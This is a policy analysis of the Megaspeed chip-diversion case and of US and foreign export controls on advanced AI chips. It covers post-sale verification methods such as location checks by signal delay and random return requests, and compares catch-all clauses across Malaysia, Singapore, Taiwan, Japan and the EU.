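Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported around 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, more than half of them from the Blackwell generation. These figures come from Bloomberg's analysis of Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, as reported by Thairath Online. The data cover only imports, so they don't show where the chips are now. According to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, the company was poised in June 2024 to buy $2 billion of Nvidia technology over the following year.

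The control list required no licence to send these chips to Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. The headquarters test would have required one if Megaspeed or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, but the evidence on this conflicts. An Nvidia spokesperson said that Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders, according to Crypto News Navigator. C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. In a letter summarising the Times report, Senator Cotton's office described near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore and executives mostly based in China. If those executives ran the business from China, BIS could have argued that its real headquarters was there, even if it had no Chinese shareholders.

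The letter also described chips reaching Megaspeed through a subsidiary of Inspur. BIS had listed Inspur's parent group in March 2023, but that did not stop an unlisted subsidiary from buying servers and reselling them.

In 2024 the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion and opened an investigation into Megaspeed. Commerce and the Justice Department disclosed this two years later, without describing the activity. If BIS judged the risk unacceptable, it could have sent Nvidia and the server makers a notice when the investigation opened. Outsiders don't know whether anyone received one, but Megaspeed's reported purchases continued.

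Officials can have good reason to hold back a notice, since it soon alerts the suspect, and investigators may prefer to let sales continue so they can follow the chips to their final users. But any chips diverted in the meantime are probably gone for good.

#### May and June 2025: a records request, a refusal to sell and a visit

In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. A request for records does not create a licence requirement, but it was a clear warning and would have made any later sale much harder to defend as an innocent mistake.

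Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. According to Fortune, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate in December 2026 that it did so because Megaspeed had refused to open some boxes. Huang also testified that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at the level of its "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). That may be true of resold chips in general, but it is less persuasive for a buyer as large as Megaspeed, which described itself as a "premier business partner of Nvidia".

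This private decision is the first step in the public record that clearly closed off a source of supply. Nvidia could make it without anyone's permission and on evidence that would not have persuaded a court, but it did not bind other sellers. Cotton's letter gives a different account of the same summer, though both could be true. It says Megaspeed stopped ordering once Malaysian and Singaporean officials began to crack down on smuggling.

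Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The two departments have not said what the agents found. The Times reported that Americans had found Megaspeed's Nvidia products still in boxes at Sedenak Tech Park in Malaysia. This is odd because a company that rents out computing earns nothing from boxed chips, which lose value in storage. But storing them breaks no rule, and a data centre may be behind schedule.

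Comparing imports with capacity gives stronger evidence. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, describes gaps between the hardware Megaspeed imported and the data-centre capacity it had declared. At eight chips to a server, 136,000 chips would fill 17,000 servers. If each server drew 10 kilowatts, as an H100 server does, they would need about 170 megawatts before cooling, and Blackwell servers draw more. If the company's sites could supply much less than that, many of the chips must have been idle or somewhere else.

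Officials could have repeated this calculation every few months as the customs data came in, without sending anyone abroad. A large and growing gap would probably have justified a notice, although a prosecutor would have needed to know where the missing chips had gone.

#### November 2026: competing accounts and a listing

Singapore's police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed for suspected breaches of Singaporean law, according to Newsio. Little more emerged from the Singaporean or US government for about a year. On 9 November 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the US Commerce Department had stopped its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributed the pause to Justice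 Department prosecutors.

The joint statement of 16 November partly supports the second account. In it, the two departments said that the Justice Department took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June 2025 check. They said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, but did not mention Nvidia's lawyer. The lawyer could have intervened and the case could also have been handed to prosecutors, so the allegation remains unresolved.

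A criminal investigation did not prevent BIS from listing Megaspeed, because a listing requires much less evidence than a conviction. BIS listed it only on 23 November 2026, about seventeen months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) gives the ground as a "significant risk" that the seven listed companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. BIS did not assert that any diversion had occurred. The companies now need a licence for everything subject to the EAR, and officials will presume denial. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly an Alibaba subsidiary, and Alibaba said it had never diverted restricted chips.

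By then Megaspeed had probably received most of the hardware it would ever get from Nvidia. The listing can still cut it off from other American companies, including suppliers of software and spare parts.

The clause on rented chips had taken effect four days before the listing. If it had existed in 2023, a seller that knew of plans to rent large numbers of the chips to Alibaba would have needed a licence. The evidence would have been an ordinary rental contract, and officials could have reviewed many of these sales without suspecting anyone of smuggling.

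Megaspeed has consistently denied wrongdoing. It said it did "lawful business" and had cooperated with American inspections, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed's cloud services were permitted. A year later, Nvidia was describing the relationship as ordinary commercial activity and its board was reviewing related issues, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026).

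#### 8 December 2026: charges

The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced the first criminal charges that link Megaspeed to smuggling. The new indictment replaces one from March and adds Chinese businessman Shuwei "Sam" Shao to the case against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang. Shao faces three conspiracy charges with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026).

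Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China, and used his own companies to hide who had ordered them. They say that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military, and that one of Shao's companies develops components for missiles and radar. They value the servers in the scheme at around $2.5 billion, according to *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. That sum is not an estimate of how much of Megaspeed's $4.6 billion in hardware went missing, because the scheme allegedly benefited others too.

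None of this has been tested at trial. Liaw is awaiting trial, and Shao and Chang are at large, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Megaspeed is not a defendant, and prosecutors have not accused Nvidia of taking part. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

If the allegations are true, the law already prohibited these sales, because the people arranging them knew where the servers were going. Officials lacked proof of that knowledge, which would have been in the private messages and accounts of people determined to hide it. An honest compliance officer at the server maker would have seen orders from Shao's companies but perhaps nothing linking them to Megaspeed.

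The conspirators allegedly prepared for inspections, which should have caught the diversion. Prosecutors say they showed American inspectors "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of machines that had already gone to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's description of the March indictment, the replicas carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. The published accounts do not establish whether inspectors saw replicas during the June 2025 check at Megaspeed.

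### Checking chips after the sale

Avellar and Grunewald assess ten chip-export verification measures that governments and companies could introduce within about a year. Six are directly relevant to a case like Megaspeed's.

| Method | What it can detect | Cost or burden | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document audit | Shipments whose papers do not match from maker to final site | Little intrusion, and software can do much of the reading | Forged papers, hidden owners, resales abroad |
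| On-site inspection | Missing or non-working chips at a declared site | Skilled staff, travel and access to the building | Replicas, copied labels, no inventory to check against |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Much the same, from a distance | Cheaper than a visit | Staged rooms or AI-generated video |
| Random return request | Chips that cannot reach a nearby US embassy in a day or two | A central chip registry, secure storage and trained embassy staff | Swapped serial numbers, convincing replicas |
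| Location check by signal delay | Chips operating far from their registered site | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers | Chips in storage or transit, manipulated signals |
| Audit of computing supplied | Customers who receive more computing than the rules allow | Intrusive, since the provider must hand over usage logs | Customers who divide work among providers |

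The researchers rate the effectiveness of inspections, return requests and location checks as high, and that of document audits as low. These ratings are judgements rather than trial results. Nobody yet uses return requests or signal delays to enforce export controls.

#### Timing a signal

The location check uses a chip's reply time to limit how far away it can be. A trusted "landmark" server sends a message that only a chip with a particular secret key can answer, and times the reply. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Guangzhou, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least about 26 milliseconds to reply over fibre.

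An operator can easily delay a reply to disguise where a chip is, but a delay makes the chip look farther away and should prompt questions. Making it look closer is harder. Avellar and Grunewald warn that dedicated fibre links could do so, which is a danger if the check allows extra time for slow, roundabout internet routes. A stricter time limit leaves less room for this trick, but more chips with poor connections would fail the check even though they are where their operators say they are. An adversary who gained control of a landmark server could fake the measurements.

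Researchers have built a rudimentary version of location verification for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require exported AI chips to have some form of location verification. Even on the highest estimate, running the landmark servers used to check chips' locations would cost less than 3 per cent of the budget request for BIS, and the chipmakers could pay for them.

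That is cheap enough to be worth doing, but it would not have resolved the doubts about Megaspeed on its own. A chip cannot respond to a signal if it is still in its box, or if its owner has sold it to somebody who keeps it off the network. If 50,000 chips did not respond, officials would have good reason to investigate but would not know whether the chips were in a warehouse in Johor or a laboratory in Chengdu.

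#### Asking for some chips back

Return requests could settle that question. BIS would choose serial numbers at random from a registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. A company that had moved a chip to Chengdu would struggle to get it to Kuala Lumpur in time. The sampling calculation for inspectors also applies here, so thirty requests would very probably expose a company that had moved a tenth of its stock.

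The burden on an honest owner is small. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year because of faults. At that rate, a company with 136,000 chips would already be replacing about 600 a year. The embassies would have more to do, since they would need secure storage and staff who can spot a chip carrying another chip's serial number. The researchers suggest starting with a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

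BIS has no central registry of who owns which chip, and would need one for the random selection. Foreign resellers would have to report each sale, and some governments might not require this. A dishonest reseller could also register a chip to a company that does not exist, although the first unanswered request would expose the false entry.

#### Counting all of them

In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the firm found all 136,000 chips, switched them on and matched their secret keys to Nvidia's records, that would be strong evidence that Megaspeed had not diverted them. Counting labels on boxes would provide much weaker evidence, given what prosecutors say about stickers on replica servers.

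The firm works for Megaspeed, so officials would want to choose some of the sites and chips themselves. A census also covers only a single day, so it could not show where a chip had been a year earlier. A company with enough warning might borrow chips to fill a gap, unless the auditors matched every serial number to a chip the company had bought.

Auditors have a similar conflict of interest if the exporters they audit choose and pay them. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit independent auditors, who could do more checks than its own staff can. No such system exists yet, and BIS would have to supervise the auditors as well as the exporters.

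#### Finding out who uses them

A prohibited customer can be using a chip even when the chip is where its owner said it was. To detect this, an auditor has to check the provider's records of how much computing it has allocated to each customer against the bills. Avellar and Grunewald wrote before the November rule on rented chips and treated these audits as a future measure. Providers now need much the same records to know whether a Chinese customer has passed the threshold.

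A customer's total work is the chips' peak speed multiplied by the share of it the customer used, the time, and the number of chips. The November threshold instead applies to the capacity available to the customer at one time, so an auditor would need to see how many chips the provider had allocated, including idle ones. Providers would also have to share information to catch a customer that splits its orders between them. Banks already do something similar to detect fraud, but cloud companies would be revealing their customers to competitors.

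#### Chips nobody has declared

In the late 1980s, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared and failed to detect its clandestine weapons programme. The agency learned from this failure and later began to consider a much broader range of information about each country's nuclear capabilities. Avellar and Grunewald draw the same lesson for chips and recommend combining several methods, using cheap continuous checks to decide where to send inspectors.

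Their methods work best on chips that an exporter has sold openly to a known company. A server that left the country under a false description will not be in the registry, and nobody will ask its new owner to send a chip to an embassy. To find it, officials still need a customs analyst who notices that a crate's weight is wrong, or an employee willing to talk.

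## Whether other governments apply the same clause

Only Malaysian officials can open a crate of servers leaving a port in Johor, so American chip controls depend on foreign officials, as weapons controls do. Members of the nonproliferation regimes address part of this problem by telling one another about the sales they refuse. The American chip rules have no comparable arrangement.

### Sharing refusals

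If Germany refuses a licence for a 100-litre fermenter ordered by a company in Damascus, the buyer will probably try a Danish or Italian maker. Germany therefore notifies the other members of the Australia Group, so that Danish officials can recognise the order if a Danish firm applies to fill it. Under the group's "no undercut" promise, which Brugger reported in 2002 alongside the new catch-all requirement, Denmark may not approve the sale without first consulting Germany.

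Denmark has promised to hear Germany's view, but it may still approve the export afterwards. As Brockmann notes, the group's guidelines leave licensing decisions to each member. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has a similar rule for its dual-use list. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a member that approves certain sensitive exports within three years of another member's refusal only has to tell the others, within 60 days of the approval.

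The Australia Group's promise covers "essentially identical" exports, which for equipment means the same or similar specifications and performance, and the same recipient. Its wording therefore doesn't cover a buyer that orders through a new company. The group's guidelines also exclude refusals under national catch-all clauses from the promise. The NSG says only that its members "are encouraged to share information" on such refusals.

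The main reason for this weakness is that officials may never receive a licence application for unlisted goods. A notice about a listed item works because every exporter of that item has to apply, so officials can compare the application with the notice. If Germany refuses a licence for ordinary aluminium tubing, a French metal dealer who knows nothing about the buyer can ship the same tubing without asking anybody. France can use the German information only if it works out which dealers might get the order and sends them its own notices.

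Catch-all refusals are also more awkward to disclose. A government can often explain the refusal of a listed item by pointing to its specifications and the destination. When it refuses an ordinary pump, the reason is usually something it has learned about the customer, perhaps from an informant. Few intelligence services would want to share that information with the Australia Group, which has 42 member states as well as the European Union, or with the NSG, which includes Russia and China.

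The EU requires more information sharing than the multilateral export control regimes do. Under its 2021 dual-use regulation, a member state must consult any other member that has refused an essentially identical transaction before approving its own, even if the goods are unlisted. A member that imposes a catch-all requirement must also tell the others which items and end users it covers. It may withhold these details if it considers them too sensitive, which is likely when the case rests on the best intelligence. The EU needs such sharing more than the regimes do because goods move freely inside it, so a buyer refused in Hamburg could otherwise have them exported through Rotterdam.

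### How often governments use the clause

The regimes keep refusal notices confidential, so outsiders cannot count them. The best public figures come from the EU, where the European Commission must report on dual-use licensing every year. In each recent year, member states have together issued tens of thousands of licences and refused several hundred applications. Refusals for unlisted goods can be only part of that total, so they number in the hundreds at most.

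The clause may stop more sales than these low numbers show, because exporters often drop an order after an official warning, and the statistics then contain neither an application nor a refusal. The numbers may equally be low because officials seldom know enough to invoke the clause. Japan's list of suspect foreign organisations grew from 160 names in 2004 to more than 700 by the end of 2023. Japanese exporters therefore have many more customers to be careful about, but the length of the list does not show how many sales they gave up.

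### Malaysia: centrifuge parts, a law, and an order on chips

The centrifuge parts that officials removed from the *BBC China* in 2003 came from Scomi Precision Engineering, a factory in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman who worked with Abdul Qadeer Khan, had arranged the contract, and a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, had worked at the plant as a consultant. Malaysian police said the contract covered 14 types of component and was worth 13 million ringgit, about $3.4 million. They accepted the company's account that it did not know what the parts were for.

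Malaysia had no general law on strategic exports at the time. The government held Tahir for four years under the Internal Security Act, which allowed detention without trial. A catch-all clause that depended on the exporter's knowledge would not have stopped the shipments if the factory believed it was supplying the oil and gas industry. Only a warning from officials could have stopped them, but officials learned of the trade from foreign intelligence after the parts had left.

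Malaysia's parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in 2010, after years of American encouragement. Section 12 covers items that are not on the Act's control list. Anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that such an item will serve a "restricted activity" must notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting it or moving it through Malaysia. The Act defines restricted activities in terms of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems.

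On 14 July 2025 the trade ministry invoked section 12 to require permits, with immediate effect, for exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of American origin. The ministry described this as a way to close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the control list.

Section 12 is an awkward basis for the order, because an exporter could argue that it does not cover a chip going to a Chinese internet company if the exporter knows of no link to a weapons programme. In practice the ministry used the catch-all clause to control the chips provisionally, as if they were on the control list, much as BIS had done with its 2022 letters to Nvidia and AMD. The ministry also had a diplomatic reason to hurry, since the press had reported earlier that month that Washington was drafting restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. That October, Malaysia signed a trade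 agreement with the United States in which it undertook to align with American export controls and keep Malaysian companies from undermining them.

The order covers only chips leaving Malaysia. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that the country neither requires a licence to import AI chips nor obliges data centres to disclose who uses them. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some customer information and caps Chinese business at 49 per cent of the services they offer.

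People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, or 700 megawatts, serves the Chinese market. The November threshold for rented chips is 760 H100s, which is 95 servers drawing a little under 1 megawatt before cooling. If only a tenth of the 700 megawatts runs such servers, that is more than 70 clusters at the threshold. The Malaysian order does not cover them, because the chips do not leave the country.

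#### Enforcement since the order

Sixteen months after the order, the ministry was still trying to find out whether chips had left Malaysia. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence and no formal request from abroad. Three days later the ministry stressed that it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any chips had been re-exported. *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that Malaysia was investigating the unit by 18 November. Johari wanted to see shipping manifests before going further, saying, "We cannot simply accuse." *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reported that the deputy minister, Sim Tze Tzin, then told parliament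 that the authorities would review under domestic law whether chips had been re-exported. Neither the ministers nor the ministry mentioned a prosecution under the 2025 order in these statements.

After BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies, Malaysia urged its data centres to cut ties with all seven (Goh, *US AI chip blacklist*, 2026). On 1 December, Malaysia asked Washington for the names of companies that import advanced Nvidia chips. Johari told parliament that Malaysia could hardly enforce the rules without knowing who imported the chips (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026).

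This complaint is partly fair. American export filings list the declared buyers, and officials can release this legally confidential information when they judge it to be in the national interest. But Malaysia has its own import records. Bloomberg had used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to estimate Megaspeed's purchases a year earlier, so the ministry could have identified at least the largest importers without American help. Data-centre tenants who bought through an agent would have been harder to find, but Malaysia could identify them itself by requiring import licences or disclosure of end users.

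### Which other laws reach the chips

Most other governments' catch-all laws would stop a server from going to a missile laboratory if the exporter or officials knew its destination. Few cover the commercial work that the November rule on rented chips targets. The table covers a shipment of Nvidia servers to an ordinary Chinese company that wants to train a chatbot. It leaves out the ordinary control lists, to which the EU, for example, added some advanced computing chips in 2025.

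| Government | What triggers the catch-all control | Does it cover the chatbot company? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Since July 2025, the departure of any high-performance AI chip of American origin | Yes, but not if the company rents chips in Malaysia |
| Singapore | Intended or likely use in weapons of mass destruction or missiles | No |
| Taiwan | A weapons use, or a buyer on the government's list | Only if the company is listed |
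| Japan | A use in weapons of mass destruction; for some goods and destinations, a use in conventional weapons | No |
| European Union | A use in weapons of mass destruction, or a military use in a country under arms embargo | Not under the common clause |

Singapore has pursued chip cases through its laws on fraud and false declarations. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Singaporean police and customs also investigated Megaspeed and other companies over possible false declarations. The inquiry led to a stern warning for one former Megaspeed executive, who had knowingly given the police inaccurate information (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Singapore's authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts.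 A fraud law can be applied without agreement on which uses of a chip are dangerous, but it fails if the buyer tells the truth or is never asked.

Taiwan's approach is closest to the American one. In June 2025 it added 601 names to its list of restricted buyers, including Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Taiwanese firms now need their own government's permission to supply either company. The foreign direct product rule already restricted TSMC's sales to Huawei, but American officials were responsible for investigating and punishing violations. The listing allows Taiwanese officials to do this under their own law, though they face the same difficulty with front companies as BIS does.

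Before Japan's revised rules took effect in October 2025, exporters of unlisted goods that might end up in conventional weapons needed a licence for most destinations only when the trade ministry told them so. They must now also apply for one if they themselves find that specified sensitive goods would be used this way. The ministry can also notify exporters that they need a licence for trusted countries, which were previously exempt, if it suspects that the goods will be sent on to another country. This power is well suited to dealing with chip diversion, although it still requires a weapons-related end use.

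In the EU, the common clause is Article 4 of the dual-use regulation. It covers weapons of mass destruction, and military uses in countries under an arms embargo. The regulation defines military use narrowly, mainly as incorporation into military goods or use in making them, so it is debatable whether training a target-recognition model in a laboratory would count. It is also unclear whether the military-use provision applies to China, because the EU's embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration, which may not be the kind of formal decision that the regulation's definition of an embargo requires.

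Articles 9 and 10 are more promising for chips. Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted goods on grounds of public security or human rights, and the Netherlands has used national controls of this sort for advanced chipmaking equipment. Article 10 lets other member states rely on that national list. If the Netherlands listed an AI chip, Germany could tell a German exporter that its shipment of the same chip needs a licence because of a possible use that threatens public security. Such a notice is a catch-all control tied to another country's list, and it requires no link to a weapons programme. It depends on one government being willing to list the chip and another sharing its concern.

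### The licence requirement for five countries

In November 2026 the United States stopped relying on end-use rules alone for five countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This is an ordinary list control by destination, so it applies regardless of what the seller knows or how the buyer plans to use the chips. US officials decide before the chips leave, and their decision doesn't depend on what Malaysian customs officers find afterwards.

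The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so a buyer who moves from Kuala Lumpur to Manila to avoid the requirement may not avoid it for long.

Companies headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is there, are exempt if they meet certain reporting requirements. The security case is that American investigators can demand records from an American parent and prosecute its managers, which they often can't do with a foreign company. But The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) points out that the exemption could favour American cloud companies over other data-centre operators in Thailand. A Malaysian operator has to wait for a licence for the same servers that an American competitor can install immediately. Being American doesn't guarantee honesty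 either, since prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The exemption would be easier to defend if BIS offered the same terms to any operator that accepted the same reporting and inspections.

The exemption does not cover the clause on rented chips, so an American operator still needs a licence to rent a large cluster in Johor to a Chinese company.

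The Bureau of Industry and Security also announced that the Commerce Department would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. The possible consequences include import restrictions, further licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the American export control system. Foreigners involved in evasion could be listed or temporarily barred from receiving American exports. The summary of the rule does not define toleration. This matters to a government like Malaysia's, whose ministers say they want to enforce the rule but lack the records to do it.

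The United States has used import restrictions to enforce export controls before. In the 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with machine tools and controllers for making quieter submarine propellers. In 1988 Congress barred Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years, and Japan tightened its controls. But Japan had already agreed to restrict such sales to the Soviet Union, while the five governments made no such agreement about chips for Chinese companies.

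#### How the five governments responded

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Singapore does not enforce other states' export controls, but that it would act against businesses that use the country to get around them and could help with American checks. According to Tham, Wong also thought Singapore could manage the loss of some transhipment trade. Figures from 2025 show that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there. Most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Wong was more concerned about local users than about the transhipment trade, and on 17 November the Singaporean and American governments agreed to work on "trusted access" for them. In a joint statement carried by Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026), two Singaporean ministries said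 they were consulting affected companies.

Malaysia told its data centres to comply and began to negotiate. It has a lot to lose, since data centres made up 43.9 per cent of all approved investment in the first half of 2026. Even before the rule appeared, bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new projects had stalled. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States. He said it would not accept a ban on Chinese or other firms that invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets. The summary of the November rule contains no such condition, so Anwar may have been describing other terms under negotiation. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers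 to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that he said five days later that talks were continuing, and that a common position among Southeast Asian countries would strengthen their case. He hoped to raise the matter with Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto.

Thailand's central bank expected only a limited impact, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026). Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported that Brazil's government had begun to assess the effects. The requirement could affect a supercomputer that the federal government plans to buy and private data centres that it encourages through its Redata programme, according to Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*.

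Brazil stands out because it is far from the Southeast Asian trade routes used in the known smuggling cases. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for never explaining why Brazil is included, and identifies TikTok's plan for a very large data centre at the port of Pecém as the most likely reason. If that is right, BIS included Brazil because of a Chinese customer whose plans were public, and "diversion" describes the risk poorly.

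### Whether chips need a regime of their own

Some specialists want chip-producing countries to agree on common controls instead. In 2022 Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, and Emily Weinstein, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, proposed a new group of allied suppliers that could restrict exports for reasons beyond the weapons covered by the existing regimes. Those regimes are poorly suited to chip controls because they decide by consensus, and Russia could block a decision in all but the Australia Group. Of the five countries in the November rule, only Brazil belongs to any of these regimes.

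A new group could start small, because most advanced chips and the machines that make them come from the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The NSG began in the 1970s with seven suppliers. Members could tell each other which licences they had refused and consult before undercutting one another, and their companies would have one set of thresholds to follow. A modest version has existed since September 2024, when BIS let countries with equivalent national controls receive certain quantum and chipmaking items without an American licence. This encourages cooperation with a reward instead of the penalty threatened in the November rule.

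The usual objection is that governments have not agreed on which uses of the chips to prohibit. The Australia Group's guidelines rest on treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, as Brockmann explains, and they commit members not to impede peaceful trade. Developing countries have still criticised the regimes, notably through three UN resolutions on peaceful uses that China proposed. No treaty prohibits a Chinese company from training a language model. Anwar calls both Trump and Xi Jinping friends, and his government has no domestic reason to treat Alibaba like a weapons programme.

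An export control regime can work without specifying a forbidden end use if its members share an adversary. During the Cold War, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) restricted Western sales to the Soviet bloc, and any member could veto an exception. Japan and the Netherlands may worry enough about China's armed forces to accept similar controls on chipmaking equipment. The Southeast Asian governments that host the data centres do not see China this way.

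American policy makes agreement even harder. BIS is now willing to consider sales of H200s to users in China, yet it wants Malaysia to police the rental of the same chips to the same companies. A partner that joined a no-undercut agreement on those terms could refuse a Chinese customer, only for the United States to supply it directly.

Washington's lack of information on where the chips go and who uses them is also probably a bigger problem than undercutting. To get that information, it needs import records and site visits from countries that make no advanced AI chips, and a suppliers' club would not include them. Nuclear suppliers needed one another's restraint because if Germany refused to sell a pump, an Italian firm could sell a similar one. But Nvidia has few foreign rivals at the top of the market, and the foreign direct product rule already covers its chips. If Huawei began to export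 competitive AI chips in large numbers, undercutting would become a serious problem, but China would be unlikely to join a group designed to restrain its own companies.

A narrower agreement looks more achievable than a general regime for chips. Governments could refuse chips for weapons programmes, which the laws in the table already cover, and share the names of buyers who have lied about end users. Malaysia has asked for names, and Singapore has complained of receiving too little information, so there is some demand for this. The agreement would help against smugglers, but a Chinese internet company could still openly train its models on rented chips in Johor. To prevent that, the United States would still have to use its own licences and its leverage over the host governments.
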